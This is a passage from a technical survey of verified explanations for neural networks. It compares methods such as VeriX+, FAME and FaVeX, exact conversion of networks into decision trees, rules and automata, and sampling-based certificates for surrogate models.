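The resulting explanation is sufficient, but it may include pixels that tighter bounds would have freed. To measure this excess, Boumazouza and colleagues use adversarial attacks to look for a counterexample for each remaining pixel. A pixel with a counterexample has to stay. The rest are undecided, and a minimal explanation could be smaller by at most their number. An exact search then tests these undecided pixels.

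The worst-case gap did not predict the actual saving well. On a convolutional MNIST network, the explanations had 122 pixels on average, of which 104 were undecided, but the exact search removed only about nine. On a convolutional traffic-sign network, 220 of 322 pixels were undecided, and the exact search removed none. Some of the remaining pixels may still be unnecessary, because the exact search keeps any pixel it can't decide in time.

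The largest test used ResNet-2B, a residual network (one with connections that skip layers), on CIFAR-10 images. Each colour value could change by up to 2/255. One round of FAME freed an average of only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes, leaving an explanation of 548 pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues also report that the full procedure, which adds the one-at-a-time tests, freed 241 pixels. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the two figures conflict if both averages cover the same images, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network, so it is unknown how much larger FAME's explanations are than a true minimal one.

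### Better orders and faster searches

VeriX+ keeps the same guarantee as VeriX and still relies on an exact verifier, but needs fewer queries. For each pixel, it first computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score when only that pixel varies. Pixels with high bounds are least likely to matter, so VeriX+ tries to free them first.

It then tests half of the pixels in one query. If the decision holds, it frees them all. If not, it splits the group and tries again. This binary search follows the same order as the one-by-one search, so it finds the same explanation. It saves the most time when long runs of pixels are irrelevant. If every pixel belonged to the explanation, the failed group queries would make the search slower than testing pixels individually. Each query also starts with the most likely rival class, because a single counterexample ends the query.

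On the convolutional traffic-sign network, starting with the most likely rival reduced the average time from 1,898 to 1,313 seconds. Binary search reduced it to 394 seconds, and the new order reduced it to 251. The new order also reduced the size of the explanations from 569 to 356 pixels. On the convolutional MNIST network, the running time fell by 90%, but the explanations stayed about the same size.

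Wu and colleagues also tested their earlier suggestion that an explanation's size shows how much to trust a prediction. On a small MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. They describe using size to detect errors as competitive with using the network's own confidence. But confidence is available immediately, while finding an explanation took about half a minute.

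*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) presents FaVeX, a tool that saves time by reusing work between queries. Two consecutive queries often differ by a single feature, so FaVeX starts branch and bound from the splits it made for the previous query. It also starts its counterexample search from the previous search's nearest miss and varies only the new feature. Once a single feature fails its test, FaVeX stops testing groups, because long runs of irrelevant features rarely follow. De Palma et al. report speed-ups of up to 13 times on networks with 20 ReLU neurons and 16 times on networks with 100. *Slice and Explain* (2026) also helps the solver, by combining slicing of the input domain with computed bounds.

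On large networks, timeouts are a bigger problem than the number of queries. De Palma and colleagues tried the standard search on a convolutional MNIST network with 230,000 ReLU neurons, letting each pixel change by 0.25. The search took four hours per image and returned 452 pixels on average. The verifier timed out on every returned pixel, so the search did not show that any of them were necessary.

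FaVeX can instead put undecided pixels in a separate group and let them keep varying in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. Across only three images, this took an average of 74 minutes per image and returned an average of 457 pixels, with counterexamples for 207 of them.

A counterexample found this way does not prove that a pixel is necessary. In a nine-feature example from De Palma and colleagues, the standard search proves that feature 8 can vary without changing the decision, but FaVeX keeps it fixed. It does so because feature 7, still undecided, is also free to vary, and changing both can change the decision. The final explanation fixes feature 7 as well, so feature 8 did not need to be fixed.

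### Why the published figures are hard to compare

The table gives averages, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Data and method | Network | Radius | Pixels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VeriX+ | 2 × 10 neurons | 0.05 | 180 | 28 s |
| MNIST, VeriX+ rerun by Boumazouza and colleagues | 2 × 10 neurons | 0.05 | 280 | 14 s |
| MNIST, FAME with exact search | 2 × 10 neurons | 0.05 | 224 | 14 s |
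| MNIST, binary search by De Palma and colleagues | a different 2 × 10 network | 0.1 | 71 | 65 s |
| MNIST, abstraction | 200 neurons per layer | 0.01 | 153 | 95 s |
| MNIST, FaVeX with undecided group | convolutional, 230,000 ReLUs | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min |
| CIFAR-10, VeriX+ | small convolutional | 0.01 | 554 | 6 min |
| CIFAR-10, abstraction | convolutional | 0.001 | 308 | stopped at 17 min |
| CIFAR-10, FAME, repeated rounds | ResNet-2B | 0.008 | 548 | 32 min |
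| CIFAR-10, FaVeX with undecided group | convolutional, 230,000 ReLUs | 0.063 | 733 | 109 min |

Rows with different radii don't show which method is better. When Bassan and colleagues raised the radius from 0.007 to 0.012 on one MNIST network, the average explanation grew from 59 to 219 pixels. Explanation length also depends on the network. De Palma and colleagues' small network had much shorter explanations than the one used for VeriX+, even though its input pixels could change by twice as much.

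Even the first two rows differ, although they use the same method, network design and radius. FAME's 224 pixels are fewer than the 280 in Boumazouza and colleagues' rerun of VeriX+, but more than the 180 that Wu and colleagues published. FAME's explanations were also slightly larger than the rerun's on one of the two traffic-sign networks (333 pixels compared with 313). The running times were measured on different computers, some with graphics processors.

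### Accepting a few exceptions

A faster search doesn't make 300 pixels any easier for a person to take in. Probabilistic explanations can be shorter because they allow some exceptions. They require the decision to hold for at least a share δ of the possible values of the free features:

```
P( κ(x) = κ(v)  |  xi = vi for all i in X )  ≥  δ
```

Izza and colleagues give an example of a decision tree with three features. Fixing features 1 and 3 guarantees the decision, but fixing only feature 3 still preserves it for 15 of every 16 combinations of the other two (93.75%), which is enough if δ is 0.93.

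The shorter explanation no longer covers every case, and the exceptions may be the cases that matter. The share of cases it covers also depends on how likely each combination of feature values is. Izza and colleagues weight all combinations equally, but combinations are rarely equally likely in real data. If a lender rejects 95% of all applications, the empty set of features counts as an explanation for every rejection at δ = 0.95, but it gives the applicant no reason.

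The deletion algorithm also stops being reliable. The earlier rule outputs 1 if x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, so at (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. With δ = 0.8, the algorithm frees x1 but keeps the other three features, because freeing any of them lowers the share to 75%. Yet with nothing fixed, the output is 0 for 13 of the 16 possible inputs, or 81%, so the empty set also qualifies. Because fixing more features can lower the share, the search can stop at an explanation much longer than necessary. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* lists some families of classifiers for which approximate versions are practical to compute.

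Anchors is similar but only estimates the share by sampling. It adds features until the estimate passes a threshold, and according to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), it has no formal guarantee on the size of the explanation. In Bassan and colleagues' tests, Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25% of its MNIST explanations and 3% of its CIFAR-10 explanations were fully sufficient. Anchors doesn't aim for full sufficiency, so these figures measure how much certainty its users give up for speed.

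### Which problems better verifiers could solve

The questions in this section differ in how hard they are for a general ReLU network:

| Question | Worst-case difficulty |
|---|---|
| Does fixing this set guarantee the decision? | NP-hard, one verifier query |
| What is a minimal set? | at most about one such query per feature |
| What is the smallest set? | Σ2P-hard |
| For what share of completions does the decision hold? | #P-hard |

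Σ2P contains problems that ask whether some choice works against every response. Here the choice is a set of features to fix, and the responses are the values of the others. Most researchers believe such problems would remain hard even with a perfect verifier. Better verifiers could therefore make minimal explanations routine to compute without making the smallest ones easy to find. The last row follows from the 3-SAT encoding. If a network outputs 1 exactly when a list of clauses holds, the share of yes/no inputs with output 1 determines how many solutions the clauses have.

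Restricting the network can make explanations faster to find. An additive model, for example, computes a separate score from each feature and adds up the scores. With two classes, the most that a feature can reduce the winning class's lead doesn't depend on the other features. We can therefore find a smallest explanation by freeing features in order, from the smallest possible reduction to the largest, and stopping before the total could erase the lead. FAME does the same calculation, but here the reductions are exact.

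The advantage disappears when features interact. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies additive networks whose parts can each take several features. These networks are more accurate than plain additive ones, but finding a smallest explanation is Σ2P-hard even when the number of features per part is bounded. The paper's method uses the additive structure to make the search practical and finds significantly smaller explanations than greedy searches do, but it still needs a verifier and an optimisation solver. Its exact guarantees do not extend to ordinary networks.

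### Training networks to have short explanations

Training can also make explanations shorter. Wu and colleagues trained a second version of their small MNIST network on adversarial examples. Its proved explanations for correct predictions averaged 128 pixels, compared with 177 for the original. These averages leave out images for which no pixel needs fixing, and the share of such images rose from 4% to 52%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 93.8% to 92.9%.

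In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025), Shahaf Bassan, Ron Eliav and Shlomit Gur trained networks to output a small set of features explaining each prediction, so no separate search is needed. The training encourages the prediction to stay the same when the other features change, but does not guarantee that it will.

A verifier could check such a set with a single query. If the network selected 50 pixels and the query succeeded, reducing the set to a minimal explanation would take at most 50 more queries, compared with 784 for a search that starts from the whole MNIST image. If the first query failed or timed out, the network's explanation would remain unproved.

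## Rules, trees and automata that reproduce a network exactly

Each explanation in the last two sections covers a single decision. A decision tree or a list of rules could describe all of a network's decisions at once, in a form people already know how to read. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, is one of the best-known early methods for extracting such a description.

TREPAN grows a decision tree on the training inputs, using the network's predictions in place of the true labels. When too few training inputs reach a node, it generates new inputs that satisfy the tests leading to that node and labels them with the network.

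A tree grown this way can match the network on every input tried and still differ from it elsewhere. In the running example, the single test "x2 > 0" separates the five sample inputs, with class 2 above the line and class 1 on or below it. But at (1, 0.2) the network predicts class 1 and the tree predicts class 2. If ties count as class 1, the two disagree on 21% of the square from −1 to 1. More queries would probably have exposed the error, but no finite number can cover every point in the square. We can either try to bound the disagreement or build a tree from the network's weights that cannot disagree with it.

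### One test per neuron

In a ReLU network, as with closed patterns, each neuron's status comes down to one linear inequality over the inputs once the earlier layers are settled. These inequalities can serve as the tests in a decision tree, and each leaf stores the formula for the output. For the running example, the tree is:

```
x1 − x2 > 0?                          (a)
  yes: x1 + x2 > 0?                   (b)
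    yes: 0.3x1 − 0.7x2 > 0?           (c)
      yes: y1 = 0.3x1 − 0.7x2
      no:  −0.4x1 + 0.6x2 > 0?        (d)
        yes: y1 = 0.4x1 − 0.6x2
        no:  y1 = 0
    no:  y1 = 0.5x1 − 0.5x2
  no:  x1 + x2 > 0?                   (b)
    yes: y1 = −0.1x1 − 0.1x2
    no:  y1 = 0
```

The six leaves are the six activation regions from the earlier table. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind, but notes that finding and storing all the pieces is difficult.

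A tree that tests all four neurons on every path would have 16 leaves, and each further neuron would double that number. In *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, Lee and Jaakkola (2019) exploit this growth by designing networks in which M neurons represent a tree with 2^M leaves. Training the network then trains a tree too large to write down.

Most of the 16 leaves in the example are impossible to reach. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) add a test only if linear programs show that the neuron can still be either on or off. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, they compare the outputs in the same way and keep splitting until each leaf has a single winning output. They prove that the tree's size grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers if the numbers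 of inputs, outputs and layers are fixed. But the degree of the polynomial is the number of inputs times the number of hidden layers, or 30 for an ACAS Xu network. Pruning also can't remove a region that exists, so a tree for the ACAS Xu network that Yarbrough and colleagues enumerated would need at least 39,835 leaves.

Chang and colleagues use the tree for verification and leave the network in control of the system. A proof about the tree also applies to the network because the two always choose the same action. The tree is easier for a solver to handle because its tests use only the inputs, while a description of the network needs an extra variable for each hidden neuron at every time step.

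Chang and colleagues tried this on Cartpole and on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Every conversion took less than a minute. Verification with the tree was up to 21 times faster on MountainCar, which has two inputs, but at most twice as fast on Cartpole, which has four. These speed-ups are for a method that approximates the reachable states with boxes every step or two. When they encoded the whole journey in one query, even a MountainCar controller with a single hidden neuron was difficult to verify. Within 60,000 seconds, the solver handled up to 38 time steps with the network and 64 with the tree. They used their own solver and left a fuller comparison with the leading verifiers to future work, so the results don't show whether those tools would gain as much from the tree.

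### Exact on the training data

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) avoid exponential growth with RENTT, an algorithm that runs the training data through the network and builds only the branches that some training input follows. In their tests, its running time grew roughly with the number of neurons to the power of 1.3 to 1.5, compared with a power of about 19 for an older exact method. They estimate by extrapolation that RENTT would convert a network with 10,000 hidden neurons in 3 to 30 minutes, using 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

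The comparison is between two different objects, though, because the older method is meant to build the whole tree, while RENTT's tree has no branch for an activation pattern missing from the training data. With the five sample inputs from the running example, RENTT would build four of the six leaves and omit the two tie regions. Monke and colleagues point out that users can add branches when new patterns turn up, but this requires going back to the network's weights. Until those branches are added, the tree is exact only for inputs whose activation pattern occurs in the training data.

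Even a complete tree can be hard to read, because each test may combine all of the inputs. The conversion also follows the neurons in order, without simplifying the result. In the running example, the tree has five tests, but two tests are enough to reproduce the decisions if ties go to class 1. The network predicts class 2 exactly when x1 + x2 > 0 and x2 > (2/3)x1.

Monke and colleagues therefore summarise the tree by computing how much each feature contributes to the output, which is the feature's value times its weight in the leaf. At (1, −1) the leaf's formula is 0.5x1 − 0.5x2, so each feature contributes 0.5. They call these "ground truth" explanations, and the arithmetic is exact. But as we saw earlier, fixing x2 alone can guarantee class 1 in a domain where fixing x1 alone can't. The equal contributions don't show this difference because they describe only one leaf. Monke and colleagues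 acknowledge that people can interpret "importance" in different ways.

### Rules for discrete inputs

If every feature takes one of a few values, the tests can be much simpler. Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, illustrate this with a small network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Write R = 1 for red and S = 1 for medium or big, and 0 otherwise. Their network then simplifies to:

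```
n1 = ReLU(3R + S − 3)
n2 = ReLU(R + S − 1)
ripe if n1 + n2 ≥ 1
```

Both neurons output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for every other tomato. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules, "if red and medium, then ripe" and "if red and big, then ripe", with "not ripe" as the default.

NN2Rules finds such rules as follows:

1. For each neuron in the first layer, assign values to the features in a fixed order. Stop when the remaining features can no longer change whether the neuron is on. For n1, "yellow" is already enough, because 3R + S − 3 is then negative for any size.
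2. Store each rule with the linear function that the neuron computes when the rule applies.
3. For a neuron in the next layer, combine the rules of the neurons that feed into it. Add up their linear functions with the appropriate weights, then repeat step 1 on the result.
4. Continue to the output and keep the rules for which the network predicts the positive class.

The fixed order makes it quick to combine rules, because two rules are compatible only if one is the beginning of the other. It also splits simple rules into several. For example, a rule list that always starts with colour needs more than one rule to express that no small tomato is ripe.

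Lal and Mithal state that the rules give the same prediction as the network on any input. This follows from the construction for a network with two classes, ReLU hidden neurons and categorical inputs. They also allow sigmoid neurons, whose output varies smoothly between 0 and 1, but NN2Rules treats these as either fully on or fully off, so the rules then only approximate the network. Numerical features must be sorted into ranges before they reach the network (three ranges per feature in the experiments), so the guarantee does not cover a network that takes the original numbers.

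The experiments used networks with two hidden layers, of six and three neurons. The shorter list in the table keeps only the rules that match at least one training example, and fidelity is that list's agreement with the network on test data.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules in shorter list | Fidelity of shorter list | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
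| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full list always has 100% fidelity. But there are so few possible inputs that we could also get an exact description by running the network on all of them and recording the results. NN2Rules compresses that description, by an amount that varies widely. Nobody is likely to read 12,802 rules about income, but the 280 rules for Nursery, which predict whether a school admits a child, are more manageable.

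Shortening the list can remove the rules that matter most for debugging. For Nursery, dropping 38 rules barely affects overall fidelity, but the shorter list reproduces only about half of the network's mistakes. A rule that no training example satisfies describes behaviour on inputs absent from the training data, where the network is more likely to make mistakes.

Lal and Mithal also report that TREPAN had fidelities of 94% to 98% on the four datasets, but only 38.5% on the Cars inputs that the network misclassified. Their comparison used a simplified version of TREPAN that learns only from the training inputs, without the generated queries that were meant to help it where those inputs are sparse.

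### Compiling yes/no networks into circuits

In a binarised network, every weight is +1 or −1 and every neuron has only two outputs. If the inputs are also yes/no values, each neuron counts how many of its inputs match the signs of its weights, and turns on if the count reaches a threshold. The network is then a logical function that we can compile into a circuit, which is a logical formula whose parts can be reused. Some kinds of circuit make it easy to answer questions about the network that are very hard to answer from the original network directly.

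A decision diagram is one of these. It works like a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin. Take a neuron that turns on when at least two of its three inputs are 1:

```
start: x1?   0 → A      1 → B
A:     x2?   0 → off    1 → C
B:     x2?   0 → C      1 → on
C:     x3?   0 → off    1 → on
```

After the tests on x1 and x2, only the number of 1s so far matters, so the paths for (0, 1) and (1, 0) meet at C. Because paths merge in this way, the diagram for a neuron with 100 inputs needs at most 5,050 tests, although those inputs have 2^100 possible combinations of values.

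We count the inputs that turn the neuron on by working up from the bottom of the diagram. From C, one of the two values of x3 leads to "on". From A, one of the four combinations of x2 and x3 leads to "on", and from B, three of the four do. The total is four of the eight possible inputs. Counting such inputs is #P-hard for a general network, but here it takes one pass through the diagram.

We can check an explanation in the same way. If x1 and x2 are both fixed at 1, the path always ends at "on", so these two features are sufficient. Each query in the deletion algorithm takes a single pass instead of a call to a verifier.

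Building the diagram for a whole network is the hard part. We have to substitute the first layer's diagrams into the second layer's, and so on, and each combination can multiply their sizes. In the worst case, the final diagram is exponentially large, which can also happen with the Bayesian classifiers that Shih and colleagues compiled. Compilation is therefore most useful for small networks that will be queried many times.

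### Learning an automaton from a recurrent network

A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, its state vector, after reading each symbol of a string. Monke and colleagues extend their tree to such networks by adding a level for each neuron at every time step, but a tree of fixed depth can't cover strings of every length.

A finite automaton can. It has a fixed number of states, moves from one to another as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects the string according to the state in which it stops. For example, two states are enough to accept exactly those strings with an even number of 1s. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build an automaton that imitates a trained network. They use L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987:

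1. Run the network on short strings and record which ones it accepts. If two beginnings lead to the same answers for every ending tried so far, treat them as the same state.
2. Propose the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
3. Look for a string on which the automaton and the network disagree.
4. If there is one, use it to separate states that should be different, and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

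For step 3, the hard one, Weiss and colleagues divide the network's state vectors into groups, beginning with a single group, and treat each group as one state of a second automaton. They explore this automaton and the proposed one side by side. When the two disagree on a string, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the grouping is wrong, they split a group and start the comparison again.

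The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven networks trained on standard benchmark languages with at most five states. In 54 further experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered the exact target language 36 times.

The counterexamples can be as useful as the automaton. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But the method never found a good automaton for this network. An automaton it extracted with 134 states did little better than chance on the training set.

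Weiss and colleagues state that the two automata can agree without being equivalent to the network. Every disagreement the method reports is real, because it has run the network on that string. But agreement shows only that the proposed automaton matches the grouping of state vectors, and both can be wrong in the same way. Suppose a network accepts strings with an even number of 1s but rejects all strings longer than 1,000 symbols. Two groups of state vectors would match the two-state automaton, and the search could end after running the network on only very short strings. In one of the 54 experiments, the method accepted a two-state automaton that was a poor match for the network.

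Work since 2024 has extended the approach to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers don't update a state vector as recurrent networks do, so *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) uses a recurrent network to approximate the transformer's behaviour and then applies the method of Weiss and colleagues. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) argues that the resulting automaton describes the intermediate network instead of the transformer. It applies the query loop directly to the transformer and extracts Moore machines, which are automata that produce an output in every state. This removes one source of error, but failing to find a counterexample still doesn't prove that the automaton matches the transformer.

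### Running the tree instead of the network

All of these methods describe a network that stays in use, so any disagreement between the description and the network weakens what we can conclude about the network. If a tree matches a controller in 99% of situations and a verifier proves that the tree never causes a crash, the controller could still cause one in the other 1%.

VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, avoids this problem by putting the tree in control. It trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network that has learned a task by reinforcement learning, and then verifies the tree. The tree runs without the network, so the safety proof holds however badly the tree imitates it. Fidelity still affects how well the tree does the task. Chang and colleagues prefer an exact conversion because, they note, imitations of this kind typically perform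 worse than the original network.

The loss in accuracy may be small for some tasks. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that many different models often predict almost equally well, which can make it possible to choose one that people can inspect.

An exact tree can also be deployed. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) converts a ReLU network into an equivalent tree and uses it as a readable program for the task. The conversion loses no performance, but the tree has to be small enough to read and run. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the exact trees took longer to choose an action when the original network had more layers.

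## Certifying how far a surrogate can be trusted

An exact tree can be too large to read, so people often settle for a simpler surrogate that only approximates the network. How far we can rely on it depends on which of three claims someone has established:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled agreement | the two models agree on a given share of test inputs | running both on a test set |
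| Probable agreement | they agree on all but a small share of a region, with a stated confidence | running both on random points from the region |
| Bounded difference | their outputs differ by at most ε at every point of a region | a proof |

Suppose a surrogate for a lending network agrees with it on 9,900 of 10,000 test applications, and 100 of the applicants are self-employed. The 99% agreement rate doesn't show where the 100 disagreements fall. If they are spread evenly, the surrogate mispredicts the network's decision for about one self-employed applicant, but if they all fall on the self-employed, it mispredicts the decision for all 100.

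Average errors have the same weakness. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) measures fidelity by the root-mean-square difference between predicted probabilities at 50,000 synthetic points. This difference is 0.1 for a surrogate that is off by 0.1 everywhere, and also for one that is exactly right at 99% of the points and off by 1, the largest possible error, at the rest.

A bound on the difference between the surrogate and the network lets us transfer proofs from one to the other. If the surrogate's output never exceeds 10 in the region, the network's never exceeds 10 + ε. If each of the surrogate's class scores is within ε of the network's and its top class leads by more than 2ε, the network picks the same class. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) notes that it is unclear how rigorous an explanation computed on a surrogate is for the original model. A bound of this kind would show that the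 explanation also holds for the original model wherever the surrogate's lead exceeds 2ε.

### Putting the two models side by side

To prove that the scores of the network and the surrogate differ by at most ε across a region, we combine the two models into one larger model. Both receive the same input, and the output is the network's score minus the surrogate's. A verifier then searches the region for an input where this difference is above ε or below −ε. If there is none, the bound holds.

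A linear surrogate fits easily into a ReLU network, because the identity ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s lets a layer pass the surrogate's value through unchanged. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* points out that verifiers can solve such problems exactly when the model and both conditions are piecewise linear.

In the running example, 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 is a surrogate for y1 that is exact in the wedge "a on, b off". The box with x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from −1 to −0.5 includes some points outside the wedge. Both models' outputs range from 0.25 to 1 in this box, so comparing the ranges proves only that the outputs differ by at most 0.75. But the network computes 0.5a − 0.2b in the box and the surrogate equals 0.5a, so the difference is −0.2b. Since b is at most 0.5, the outputs differ by at most 0.1.

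*Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) compares two networks by computing bounds on the difference between their outputs as well as on each network's outputs. Its method can also check whether two networks always choose the same class. We could find the largest difference exactly with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) describes such programs for finding a network's worst violation of a constraint, but notes that exact methods usually work only for moderately sized networks.

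For a decision tree, we can check one leaf at a time. If each test involves a single feature, the inputs that reach a leaf form a box, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes how to compute these boxes by walking through the tree. The tree's output in a leaf is a constant v, so the verifier checks that the network's output stays between v − ε and v + ε throughout the leaf's box. If the tree predicts classes, the verifier checks that the network always predicts the leaf's class there.

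The previous section's tree tests only whether x2 > 0, and its class-2 leaf fails this check. If ties count as class 1, a verifier can prove the class-1 leaf correct, so the tree and the network disagree only in the upper half of the square. We could split the class-2 leaf and check the parts again.

Vidal and Ferry note that comparing two decision trees takes polynomial time, while comparing a tree with an ensemble of trees is NP-hard. Comparing a tree with a ReLU network is NP-hard even when the tree has a single leaf, because the comparison is then an ordinary verification query. Vidal and Ferry also mention the compromise of requiring exact agreement only in plausible regions of the input space.

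### Growing a box around one input

A local surrogate, such as one from LIME, usually comes with only the input it explains, not a region over which to check it. In *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024) look for the largest box around that input in which the surrogate stays within a chosen tolerance of the model's output. A user can then tell whether the surrogate applies to a new case by comparing each feature with the box's lower and upper limits.

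The guarantee is probabilistic and does not cover every point in the box. In the paper's experiments, the surrogate is within tolerance on at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence. The remaining 1% can be anywhere, so if income is a feature, the surrogate could be wrong for everyone in the top 1% of the box's income range.

If the surrogate were within tolerance on less than 99% of the box, the chance that 459 random points would all pass would be below 0.99^459, or about 1%. A single test would therefore need 459 points for 99% confidence. The search runs many tests, and a bad box could pass any of them by luck, so the required number grows from about 500 points for the first test to about 1,340 for the hundredth. To use the method, one only needs to be able to run the model on any input and to know the minimum and maximum value of each feature.

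The box grows as follows:

1. Vary one feature at a time, keeping the others at their values in the input, and find the range in which the surrogate works.
2. Combine the features into larger groups, adding one feature at a time. The ranges found so far limit the search.
3. For each group, draw random points until 100 of them are within tolerance. Search for the box that contains the input and as many of these points as possible, but no failing point. Then extend its sides until they meet a failing point or the limit of the search.
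4. Test the box on new random points. If any point fails, add it to the failing points and search again.

The surrogate 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 approximates the network around the input (0.5, −0.5), with a tolerance of 0.1. If only one feature varies, the surrogate stays within tolerance for x1 from −0.7 to 1, or for x2 from −1 to 0. The box combining these ranges includes (1, 0), where the network's score is 0.3 but the surrogate gives 0.5. The largest box where the surrogate stays within tolerance at every point has x1 from −0.525 to 0.825 and x2 from −1 to −0.325.

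Havasi and colleagues prove that finding the largest box, even approximately, can require roughly as many model runs as there are ways to choose half of the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. They therefore limit the search, so it may return a box smaller than the largest one, but the guarantee still holds for the box it returns.

They compared the method with a sphere around the input and with a box that grows greedily. The table gives their results for linear surrogates of a ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons. Volumes are given as average base-10 logarithms, so a difference of 1 means ten times the volume.

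| Dataset | Features | Sphere | Greedy box | Their box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Boston | 13 | −1.4 | −0.9 | 5.7 |
| Wine | 13 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Cancer | 30 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 18.8 |

On the cancer data, the box has over 10^14 times the volume of the greedy one, but with 30 features its sides only need to be about three times as long. The search took an average of 269,000 model runs per box. In a separate test on synthetic data, the boxes contained 79% of the data points in the input's cluster when the data had two features, but only 32% when it had ten.

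The tolerance in these experiments was also loose. A surrogate passed at any point where it predicted the same class as the network, even if the network was 99% confident and the surrogate 51%.

Havasi and colleagues also tested whether a box can expose a misleading explanation. They took surrogates that gave an important feature zero weight and compared them with two random forests, one that used the feature and one that did not. The boxes were much narrower along that feature when the model used it. However, the test included only inputs where the surrogate failed over most of the feature's range, so it shows that the method can detect a serious error but not how often it would do so. One box was also small for a model that ignored the feature, so a narrow box does not prove that an explanation is misleading.

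### Certifying a cube by sampling

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, aim to bound the difference at every point in a region, again only by running the model. Their region is a cube centred on the input. Around (0.5, −0.5) in the running example, the largest such cube extends 0.25 each way and has about a quarter of the area of the best box.

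The algorithm draws random points in a cube and certifies the cube if the surrogate is within tolerance at all of them. It then tries a larger cube after a success or a smaller one after a failure, and returns the largest cube it certified. It can draw the points uniformly or around randomly chosen centres. An adaptive version repeatedly drops the half of the centres where the surrogate does best and samples more around the others.

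Uniform sampling gives a weaker guarantee when less of the region has surrogate error close to the maximum. Let p be the share of the region where the error is within a chosen margin of its maximum. The chance that Q samples all miss this part is at most e^(−Qp). For Q = 1,000, this bound is 0.005% when p = 1% but 90% when p = 0.01%.

Users don't know p, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the sampled errors. If the samples all miss a small area where the surrogate fails badly, the estimate won't account for it. They also give a formula that does not use p, but it is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Havasi and colleagues' test allows 1% of the box to fail, and in return its confidence depends only on the number of samples.

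If we know the maximum rate L at which the network's output can change, we can certify the surrogate near the input without samples. If the surrogate is exact at the input and its slope has length s, it differs from the network by at most ε within a distance of ε/(s + L). In the running example, this distance is 0.1/(0.71 + 0.76), or about 0.07. This proves the bound inside a circle of that radius, but the circle is much smaller than the full region where the bound holds, and we cannot determine L by running the network on samples.

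On a synthetic function with ten inputs, the correct cube extended 0.1 in each direction. With ten samples per cube, the adaptive method's cubes extended 0.142 on average. With 10,000 samples, they extended 0.1, but sampling around random centres without adapting still gave 0.117. An average above 0.1 means at least some runs certified cubes containing points outside the tolerance. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 samples per cube, the methods took between 0.6 and 14 seconds, while an adapted general-purpose optimiser took almost five minutes.

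Dhurandhar and colleagues then certified explanations from LIME and SHAP for image classifiers and for models of credit and heart data, with a tolerance of 0.25. LIME's cubes were usually larger than SHAP's. But in one credit example, LIME's surrogate was outside the tolerance even at the input it was meant to explain, so it had no cube.

They also report that reusing certified explanations could save 80% of the model queries on the credit data. They reused an explanation whenever the most important 60% of an applicant's features fell inside the cube, so the certificate does not cover applicants whose other features fall outside it. For those applicants, the evidence is a separate measurement in which the error usually stayed within tolerance.

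### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* gives a guarantee for surrogates that use at most k yes/no features and exactly match the model at the explained input. If the model is a classifier, the guarantee covers inputs with the same surrogate score as the explained one. The share of these inputs that the model classifies differently from the explained one is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the surrogate's average squared error on a suitable scale. A larger σ means the inputs stay closer to the explained one.

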